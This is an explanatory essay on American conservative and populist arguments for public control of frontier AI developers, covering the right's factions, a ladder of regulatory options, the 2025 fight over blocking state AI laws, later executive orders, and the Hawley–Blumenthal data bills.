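# Conservative and populist arguments for public control of AI, and how they compare with the left's

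## Background: the American right and Silicon Valley up to January 2025

Since 2025, part of the American right has argued that decisions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must not be left to the executives of the companies that build it. Senators, pastors, broadcasters and former aides to President Donald Trump make this case. They give religious, national and democratic reasons: humans have a dignity and authority that machines may not take, the companies' interests are not the country's, and nobody elected the executives. Most of these people support Trump, but his administration has mostly sided with the companies, so they are arguing with their own government and with the investors and founders who joined its coalition around the 2024 election.

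The argument concerns a handful of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each developer decides how large a model to train, which skills to give it, and what data it learns from, which can include books, websites, computer code and users' conversations. The developer also sets the release date, chooses who gets access first, and writes terms of use that forbid some applications. No federal statute requires a new AI model to go through a step comparable to the regulatory approval a drug company needs before it can sell a new medicine.

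Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that joins can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The order may not be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it sets no penalty for companies that don't join. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, as Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

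By the autumn of 2026, the companies no longer made these decisions entirely on their own, because they faced pressure from the executive branch. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, an essay hostile to the industry, mentions interventions by the administration to halt the distribution of models it considered a danger to national security. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the voluntary arrangement a de facto licensing system. But officials had finished the framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so voters could not look up what the government had asked of the companies. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered.

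### Populists, national conservatives and the tech right

Populism sets ordinary people against an elite that, populists say, rules in its own interest. It exists on both the left and the right, and the definition doesn't specify who the elite is. For American conservatives, the elite long meant officials, professors and journalists, and later came to include technology executives.

National conservatism is a movement on the right that puts nation, religion and family above free markets. Its yearly conference, NatCon, began in 2019. Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues drafted the movement's statement of principles in *National Conservatism*. The statement endorses private property and free enterprise and rejects state planning of the economy, but adds that "the free market cannot be absolute". It accuses transnational corporations with little loyalty to any nation of censoring political speech,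 flooding the country with pornography and addictive substances, and encouraging obsessive habits. Its article on race affirms the teaching from Genesis that God made only human beings in his image and so gave them equal worth.

The statement doesn't mention AI, but it outlines most of the later case against the AI companies. It also calls for a "drastic reduction" in the administrative state, the body of federal agencies that make and enforce rules. This creates a difficulty for that case, because a government office that licenses AI models would be one more such agency. The signers included Brad Littlejohn, a writer on Christian ethics who later became a critic of the AI industry, and Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist whose circle supplied much of the tech right.

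The tech right consists of investors and founders allied with Republicans who want light regulation and fast AI development. According to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, they believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects the firms already on top and helps China, and that one federal law should replace state rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are among the group's largest political donors. The group takes part of its attitude from effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible and expects people to learn its dangers through experience. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* explains the movement's sudden popularity as a counterweight to AI safety and, more broadly, to public worry about technology.

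These people may not belong firmly to the right, as one of them, the investor Balaji Srinivasan, has said. The Illiberalism Studies Program's *Neither Left nor Right but Tech* discusses an interview in which he accepted the label "tech right" as a description of where the group stood relative to the Democrats at the time. But he thought that after the 2024 election the group might well find itself on "the internationalist left of the Republicans".

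Nicastro (2026) divides the right into three camps on AI in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, an article for The American Conservative. He calls the first the Skeptics and considers them arguably the most conservative, in the sense that they want to conserve an existing order. They come from the religious and populist right. They fear for workers' jobs, children and local communities, and they object to the concentration of power in "a tiny and unaccountable elite". They tend to propose limits, for instance on minors' access to chatbots or on data center construction. Nicastro finds some of these proposals vague, above all on labor, a subject that makes Republicans uncomfortable. He names Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri as a leading voice, and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah as more establishment figures who share the concern.

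The second camp is the techno-optimists, who see far more to gain than to fear from rapid development. Their policy views are roughly those Gage attributes to the tech right. Nicastro writes that they hold "the commanding heights" of the Trump administration and have the money and the momentum, although the departure of David Sacks, the investor who served as Trump's AI czar, left something of a vacuum. The third camp is a business-minded middle that is less attached to either vision. Nicastro expects that sustained voter hostility could push more of these moderates toward the Skeptics. He still doubts that the Skeptics will win, because they lack a clear positive vision and inertia favors the builders.

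Nicastro offers the scheme as a useful heuristic, and it does not fit every case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees on China policy with the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, both of which are otherwise friendly to AI. People on the right also disagree about whether the government should own shares in AI companies. Nicastro describes the Alliance for a Better Future, which Littlejohn advises, as a socially conservative policy group and quotes Littlejohn among the Skeptics, but Gage lists the group as a pro-AI ally of the tech right's political network.

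Other writers divide the right into fewer camps. Chronicles' *MAGA’s Transhumanist Tension* divides it into humanists and transhumanists, terms that come from one side of the dispute, and places Vice President JD Vance among the transhumanists. A writer in The American Conservative grants that boosters and skeptics each see "something real" but complains that neither camp offers enough.

### A ladder of public control

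Public control means any arrangement by which elected bodies, courts or voters can bind AI developers. The proposals differ a great deal in how much control they would take from companies, and can be ordered from the lightest to the heaviest.

1. Disclosure: the developer must publish facts about its models, such as how it tests them and what has gone wrong, and keeps every decision for itself.
2. Liability: a court can make the developer pay for harm it has caused, and under strict liability it pays even if it was not careless.
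3. State law: a state legislature writes duties of its own, as California, New York and Illinois have done with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.
4. Testing: a government body examines a model before release, by agreement or by compulsion, but has no power to stop it.
5. Pre-release approval: the developer may not release a model until a government body has tested and cleared it.
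6. Public ownership: the government holds shares in the developer, or owns it outright, and has an owner's say in what it does.

Disclosure and liability both leave a developer's choices to the developer, though liability makes bad choices cost money. Approval takes away the developer's control over the release date, and its conditions can also affect training. Only ownership directly affects the choice of what to build. Maginnis reported in *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026) that more than 60 Trump allies, including the chairwoman of a group called Humans First, asked for the fifth rung in May 2026. The June executive order gave them a voluntary form of the fourth rung.

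State law differs from the other rungs because it concerns who makes the rule rather than what the rule demands. A state could in principle require anything from disclosure to approval. State law has its own rung because so much of the politics is about preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. A Senate draft of September 2026 addressed both questions. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models. The same draft would have overridden the states' AI laws. A conservative who cares about both questions could therefore gain the fifth rung but lose the third, state law, in a single vote.

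The president could also veto any such bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November elections, Londono (2026) pointed out that members who wanted heavy regulation would face a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He welcomed this as a chance for a narrower law.

### From social media to AI

The right's distrust of technology companies is older than ChatGPT and comes mainly from disputes with social media companies. In October 2020 Twitter, citing its rules on hacked material, blocked links to a New York Post story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, whose father was then running for president. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump's accounts, citing their rules on incitement. Many conservatives believed that private firms had interfered in an election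 and then silenced a sitting president.

Conservatives of an older school would have replied that a company may run its property as it likes and that unhappy users can go elsewhere. Those making the new complaint rejected that reply, arguing that a few firms now controlled the places where politics happened and that users had no sizable alternative. A September 2022 column in Jewish World Review argued that governments traditionally granted corporate charters on condition that the business serve the national interest and the common good, so a company that acts as a censor has violated that condition and the state must rein it in. The column called for vigorous antitrust enforcement and for common-carrier regulation, which would require platforms, like railways or telephone companies, to serve all comers on equal terms.

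Hawley had already made the case in *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021), which compared the technology companies to the railroad and oil monopolies of the late nineteenth century and took Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against the trusts as its model. The book itself became part of the right's grievance when Simon & Schuster dropped it after the Capitol attack. The conservative house Regnery then published it.

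It is hard to establish whether the platforms treated conservatives worse for the same conduct, because users on the two sides did not post the same things, but the belief that they did was enough to matter politically. In Nguyen's report for The Verge from the 2025 NatCon, Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the Trump White House's AI Action Plan and is not hostile to the industry, traced the right's hostility to AI to the conviction that technology companies had colluded against conservatives. People with that conviction did not need a theory of machine intelligence to worry about a chatbot, because they believed they had already seen how a small group of executives in California would use private rules that governed everyone's speech.

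Hawley moved to AI early. In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, he was circulating five principles for AI legislation to colleagues, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), which called him a right-wing populist and remarked on his unusual alignment with Richard Blumenthal, a liberal Democrat. Blumenthal chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. A week later the two introduced a bill under which Section 230 immunity would not apply to claims based on generative AI, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023). Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Conservatives had spent years attacking it over social media, and the bill extended that effort to AI.

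At a July 2023 hearing, Hawley questioned Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He asked about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and AI-related jobs moving abroad, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). His complaints about the industry now went beyond censorship.

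After several such hearings, the senators announced a full framework in September (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review*, 2023). The one-page text from Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a license. To hold a license, a company would need programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit.

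Victims could sue when a model breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognize. Developers would disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers access to the data they need to evaluate models. Export controls would keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia. People could demand human review of an AI system's adverse decisions about them, and generative AI for children would face strict limits.

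The framework includes disclosure and liability, and it sits just below pre-release approval on the ladder. The government would license developers, who would still test their own models, whereas an approval rule would require the government to clear each model. Even so, a populist Republican had endorsed a federal licensing agency for AI more than a year before Trump returned to office. He used the language of consumer protection, and the framework does not mention God or the nature of man. Congress did not enact the framework.

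The rest of the movement was not yet against AI either. At the NatCon of July 2024, Kara Frederick, who directed technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, asked conservatives for an "affirmative vision for AI", as Pero reported in *Some ‘Affirmative’ Conservative Solutions to Big Tech Dangers* (2024). Frederick wanted American models with American values as a bulwark against Chinese ones, and a digital bill of rights to protect the freedom of families and individuals to compute as they see fit. She said that human beings are "image bearers of God" and can and should bend the machines to their will. In the same session Mike Benz, a former State Department official, spoke about what he called the censorship industry, which he said originated in NATO. He saw at least as much danger in the state as in the companies, and demanded limits on the use of AI by the military and intelligence services.

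By then, a much darker view had an audience on *WarRoom*, the programme of Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Its transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, spent years attacking transhumanism, the view that technology should be used to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. His book *Dark Aeon* (2023) treats it as a rival religion whose believers expect from machines what Christians expect from God. Allen has also made his case in terms more familiar to the movement. At a debate in Dallas in September 2026, he called the data center an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants", as Smith reported in *AI loses a Dallas debate* (2026).

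### The inauguration of January 2025

On January 20, 2025, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google stood near Trump in the Capitol Rotunda as he took the oath of office. Three days earlier, Bannon had learned on air that the ceremony would move indoors because of the cold, and guessed at the reason: "Just because the oligarchs are there." Inskeep (2025) interviewed him for NPR after the broadcast and noted in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* that President Biden had used the same word in his farewell address.

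Bannon distinguished between oligarchs on Wall Street and those in Silicon Valley, and denied that the Silicon Valley group had bought its way in. He said that Zuckerberg, Bezos and Andreessen had come to surrender after the movement broke them, and that Trump was showing them off. Inskeep asked whether Trump might instead be using Bannon's side, and Bannon answered that the movement was Trump's to begin with. He also credited Musk for his money, his social media platform and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project that Bannon hoped would help take down the federal regulatory apparatus. His immediate quarrel with Musk was over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled workers from abroad. AI did not come up in the published interview.

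In one passage, Bannon went beyond visas. He said the men of Silicon Valley have a different idea of how people should govern themselves, which he called "techno-feudalism", and that "they don't believe in the underlying tenets of self-governance". Because this is a claim about who rules, it would apply to whatever the same men built next, including the AI they were building in 2025.

While the technology companies seemed to belong to the Democrats, conservatives could attack them without hurting their own side, and doing so united the right. The alliance made the companies' leaders Trump's donors and guests, so a demand for public control of AI was now a demand that a Republican president restrain his own supporters. Littlejohn's *The right’s looming war over AI*, in WORLD, describes Zuckerberg, "until recently a pariah on the right", sitting next to Trump at a White House dinner in September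 2025, on the same day that Hawley attacked the AI companies at NatCon a few blocks away.

Both wings opposed the federal bureaucracy, and for a time this held them together. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* calls DOGE the most ambitious expression of the partnership because it joined traditional conservatives' complaints about executive overreach to the industry's complaints about red tape. AI was bound to strain the alliance, because agreeing to shrink the government did not settle what to do about a new power outside it, and on that question the wings wanted opposite things. The founders wanted regulators out of the way so that they could build, while populists objected to rule by unelected people, an objection that applies to chief executives as easily as to civil servants.

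Conservatives disagreed about whether the tension between populists and the technology sector had to end in a break. Vance, who had ties to both wings, tried to reconcile them in a speech at the American Dynamism Summit in the spring of 2025. In *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, Farrell took Vance's repeated denials of any tension as excellent evidence of it, but noted that an earlier conservative coalition with "spotty welding" had lasted for decades. An essay in City Journal was more hopeful, describing techno-optimists and populists as old partners in an American argument between liberty and order, each of whom needs the other. Bannon spoke of "huge, almost unbridgeable differences", as quoted in New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*. The political theorist Greg Conti, cited in Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*,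 came to see the split over AI as the most important influence on the future of the American right. The New Atlantis wrote that the alliance both began and ended in 2025, and judged that the technology sector's priorities had won.

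## Elected accountability: the fight over blocking state AI laws, from May 2025

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress were drafting a budget bill that contained much of Trump's domestic programme, including tax cuts and border funding. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The proposal gave conservative critics of the AI companies their first large fight. They began to argue more in terms of democracy, because the dispute was about which elected officials, if any, could regulate the industry.

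### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. The same section barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace a human decision or materially influence it. On that wording, the ban covered not only chatbots but also software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers.

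States could still enforce provisions that carried criminal penalties. Any other law on AI had to pass three tests. Its main purpose and effect had to be clearing the way for AI, any substantive requirement it put on AI had to apply to comparable software too, and any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. A company could have argued that an ordinary consumer protection statute failed the first test, because it treats AI like everything else but was not written to speed AI adoption. The law firm DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) left open what would happen to such statutes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, warned in its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) that the ban could void a wide range of state laws without offering federal rules in their place.

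The sponsors used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that do not concern spending, revenue or debt. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the House's AI task force, argued that the ban qualified because it was a condition of spending the $500 million. He also hoped it would not have to last the full ten years. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, called the ban a "giveaway to big tech" and failed to get it removed. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

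Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology advisers, supported the ban, which was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

### Who on the right opposed it

Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the bill. In June she said that she had not known about the ban, that it violated states' rights, and that she would vote no if the bill came back from the Senate with the ban still in it, Fox News reported. The bill had passed the House by one vote, so the threat was serious. Greene argued that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so it was dangerous to stop states from regulating it for that long. She told Salon that the ban was "not what President Trump ran on". Speaker Mike Johnson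 thought the ban vital to national security and indicated that it would stay, according to *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025).

Bannon was angrier, saying on *WarRoom* that "the most irresponsible people" were building AI in pursuit of eternal life, money and power, and that it had to stop. Salon pointed out that he was also feuding with Musk at the time, and that his attacks on AI may have been part of that feud.

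Seventeen Republican governors took a milder line. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the group, and Cox signed, but DeSantis did not. In a June 27 letter to the leaders of both chambers, the Republican Governors (2025) praised the budget bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but asked the leaders to remove this one clause. They objected that it would suspend existing protections before anyone had written federal rules. They also called taking away every state's power over a technology in this way, without real public debate, "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned".

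Lower-ranking Republican state officials made similar arguments. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", as quoted in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. South Carolina's attorney general, Alan Wilson, complained in a statement carried by MarketBeat that Congress wanted to restrict the states instead of offering its own solutions.

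Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the central figure in the Senate. Her state, home of the country music business, had passed a law in 2024 to protect people's likenesses from generative AI. She, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky were among the Republicans who wrote to the majority leader, John Thune, partly out of concern for existing state laws, according to *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws*. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) explained that the ban could also have halted Tennessee's rules on deepfakes and on AI in education.

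### The 99–1 vote

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, replaced the flat prohibition with a funding condition. To get a share of $500 million in new broadband funds, a state would have to agree not to enforce its AI laws. Opponents thought much more money was at stake. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the revised text would let federal officials take back the broadband program's entire $42.45 billion, most of which had nothing to do with AI, and reissue it with the new condition attached. Cruz read the condition more narrowly.

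Blackburn then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the period from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Cantwell called the result "Section 230 on steroids" because it would shield AI companies from state rules as well as lawsuits, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Within days Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the clause. Early on July 1, during an all-night session, the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

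The 99-1 vote exaggerates how many senators objected to the ban. Cruz voted to delete it because, after Blackburn left, he had nothing to gain from losing narrowly. The broad coalition outside the Senate is better evidence of opposition. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with organizations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

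### The argument from accountability

Together, the opponents' statements make one argument. People harmed by a technology should be able to remove whoever sets its rules. AI executives now set most of the rules, and voters cannot remove them. Congress could take over, but it has not. State legislators and governors can act, many already have, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. The federal government should therefore leave states free to regulate AI.

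Amy Kremer, a founder of the Tea Party movement who now works at Humans First, made the complaint about executives most bluntly. She wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that the billionaires who once censored conservatives were now setting AI policy while the movement's own members "don't even get a seat at the table". Many of the people harmed by AI are not customers, so they can't discipline a company by leaving it, as a libertarian would propose. For example, an applicant whom a hiring program rejects did not choose the program and can't cancel it.

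Congress has acted on at least one harmful use of AI. Three days before the House vote, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law does not regulate how companies develop or test their models. By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but Congress had still not passed a general law on the companies that build AI.

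The argument is weakest where it moves from elected officials in general to states in particular. The 215 representatives who voted for the ban were elected too, and they face voters every two years. If accountability to voters is all that matters, a federal ban is as legitimate as a state law. The governors avoided this difficulty by adding two other reasons. They objected to the procedure, because Congress had buried the clause in a huge bill and at least one member admitted voting for it without knowing it was there. They also appealed to the old federalist idea of states as "laboratories of democracy", where fifty legislatures try policies on a small scale and Congress copies what works.

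### What one Republican state required

Utah, which the governors cited in their letter, had one of the laws at stake. Cox signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in March 2024. It required businesses that used generative AI to deal with consumers to say so clearly if a consumer asked. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors or accountants, had to say so at the start. A company accused of deceiving consumers could not defend itself by blaming the AI. The state's consumer protection division could impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The act also set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with a "learning laboratory", where companies could test new products under relaxed rules.

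A year later the legislature narrowed the act. The consumer's request now had to be clear and unambiguous, and professionals had to volunteer the information only in high-risk exchanges, such as when an AI collected health data and gave medical advice. Lawmakers also extended the act from 2025 to July 2027.

Under the House ban, Utah could have kept the law's laboratory, which exists to help companies put AI into use. It could not have enforced the disclosure duty, which applies only to AI and carries civil fines. Utah's experience fits the governors' picture of states as laboratories quite well, since the legislature tried a rule, found it too broad and trimmed it within a year. But the rule is on the lowest rung of the ladder of public control, and it binds the businesses that use AI much more than the developers that train it.

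### The replies

Supporters of preemption make the serious practical objection that fifty legislatures can produce fifty sets of rules. When the Senate removed the ban, nearly 100 state AI laws stayed in force and legislators had proposed nearly 1,000 more, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, told the House committee that a big company could afford to work through a patchwork of state rules but a small innovative one could not. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (2025) that "a parochial patchwork of rules" would burden innovation, investment and competition. He would have preferred outright preemption to the bargain over broadband money. Some Democrats, including the governors of California and Colorado, have shared the worry.

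The objection is reasonable for a law like Utah's, because a start-up selling a customer-service chatbot in twenty states would have to check twenty definitions of disclosure. It applies less to laws aimed at frontier developers, who are few and rich. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The companies that lobbied hardest for the ban were also among those best able to afford lawyers, so the populists doubted that small firms were the real concern.

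Obernolte and the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, also argued that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Guthrie's example was a data center that draws its power from another state. Few lawyers doubt that Congress can set a national standard for AI and override conflicting state rules. The House clause was unusual because it overrode state rules without setting a standard. Some critics held that it violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Both sides could have cited *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order states to refrain from legislating, though it may give private companies a federal right to be free of state rules.

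The interstate point is a stronger objection to the accountability argument itself. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California requires changes to that model, they also affect people in Arkansas, who cannot vote out a California legislator any more than they can vote out a chief executive. The principle that people should be able to remove those who set the rules therefore gives Utah a stronger claim to regulate how a Utah business talks to its customers than it gives any state to regulate how a company trains a model.

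Johnson's appeal to national security is a version of the wider claim that delay would help China. The governors accepted that AI is part of the competition with China, but denied that this justified sacrificing Americans' health and safety. Kremer replied that the companies making the argument also wanted to sell China the chips it needs.

### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders in the House tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They were likely to attach the provision to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Hawley, Greene and Sanders spoke out against it (*Technology States Fight Trump's AI Push*, 2025). This time Trump backed preemption openly,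 and a draft executive order on the subject leaked. Congress passed the defense bill without the provision.

On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to the federal broadband money left over after paying for networks. Cruz's bill had also used broadband money to put pressure on states. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, had explained the appeal of this approach to *Reason* in June, saying that a state that stands to lose billions may decide not to enforce a badly designed law.

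DeSantis was the most direct of the three governors. He said that a president cannot preempt state legislation by executive order, though Congress could by statute, and that Florida would go ahead with its own AI bill. He had earlier called taking AI regulation away from the states a subsidy to Big Tech. Sanders had already urged Washington in November to drop preemption and protect children and communities. Cox was more conciliatory. He wanted the country to lead in AI and the states to keep their power to protect children and families. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, took the same legal position as DeSantis. He wrote within days that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state regulation of AI.

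The administration could still pressure legislators. In early 2026 Fiefia sponsored an AI Transparency Act in Utah that went much further than the 2024 law. It would have required the largest developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and protecting children, and to report safety incidents. The White House wrote to Utah's Senate leadership in February that it was categorically opposed, and the bill did not become law. The administration had intervened against a fellow Republican's bill in a Republican state without a lawsuit or a vote in Congress. People who make the accountability argument warn about this sort of intervention, although Utah's legislators could have passed the bill anyway and gone to court over it if necessary.

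It is less clear why Colorado replaced its AI law. In 2024 the state passed a broad law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that leads to decisions disfavoring certain people. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had disliked state-by-state regulation long before they were filed.

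### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute blocks state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Congress did not enact one. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed that law. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

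The task force's efforts had also not produced a ruling on preemption by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Justice Department did support xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of real people, but that case concerns free speech, not preemption, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. In September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and the company appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The case is politically awkward for conservatives because Sanders and the other governors had cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people as a model of common sense, while the administration's lawyers sided with Musk's company against a similar law.

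The most developed attempt at a federal statute comes from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of June 2026 would have made large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks while barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, built around audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would stop states from putting new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections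 for minors, purchasing rules, and rules for businesses and individuals who use AI.

A bill of this kind tests whether conservatives want state power for its own sake or only until Congress acts. In 2025 Greene defended state power unconditionally: "We should be reducing federal power and preserving state power." Most of the others left room for a federal law. The governors objected that federal rules did not yet exist. DeSantis conceded that Congress may preempt state laws. Hawley had proposed a federal licensing body in 2023. In December 2025 Blackburn, who did most to defeat the moratorium, announced her own federal AI bill, whose full title includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos." These politicians defend the states' power until Congress passes an adequate law, and they would still have to agree on what is adequate.

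Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" for the FRONTIER Act, which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. This would address much of the accountability argument, since voters in any state could still demand more than Congress gave them. But it would do little for a company that wants one rulebook, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective. Utah's 2024 disclosure law would survive under either version of the act, because it governs businesses that use AI. The July text would stop Utah from passing the bill that the White House opposed in 2026, but Trahan's floor would allow it if it required more of developers than the federal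 law did.

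## Personal data and children: the bills of 2025 and 2026

Three weeks after the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill about the data used to train AI. Developers train their models on large amounts of text, pictures and recordings, much of it copied from the public web, and they seldom asked permission from the people who had created or disclosed it. Hawley called this "the largest intellectual property theft in American history", according to Townhall. His charge gave more people a grievance against AI developers, since even someone who has never used a chatbot may have produced material used to train one.

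### Property, privacy and surveillance

Writers, musicians and photographers complain that a company copied works they own, without paying, to build a product that may compete with them. At NatCon in September 2025, Hawley told the authors in the room that their works "have already been taken", as quoted in Blaze Media's *'Transhumanist goals': Sen. Josh Hawley reveals shocking statistic about LLM data scraping*. He said that language models had trained on enough copyrighted works to fill the Library of Congress 22 times, and had taken in every published word in every language. The last claim can't be literally true, because much print has never been digitized. He wanted Congress to create property rights in specific forms of data and let people sue the companies that use it.

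Privacy is about what people reveal, such as an illness, a daily route or a list of purchases. Copyright does not protect these facts, and exposing them can hurt someone even if they have no market value. Blumenthal centered his case for the bill on privacy, saying that people need their own legal tools and should not have to rely "on government enforcement alone", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley.

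The complaint about surveillance is a fear of companies and the state acting together. A company gathers records for business reasons and sells access to the police, who can then search information that no legislature ordered anyone to collect. Libertarians who dislike the other two complaints can share this one, because it is partly a fear of government.

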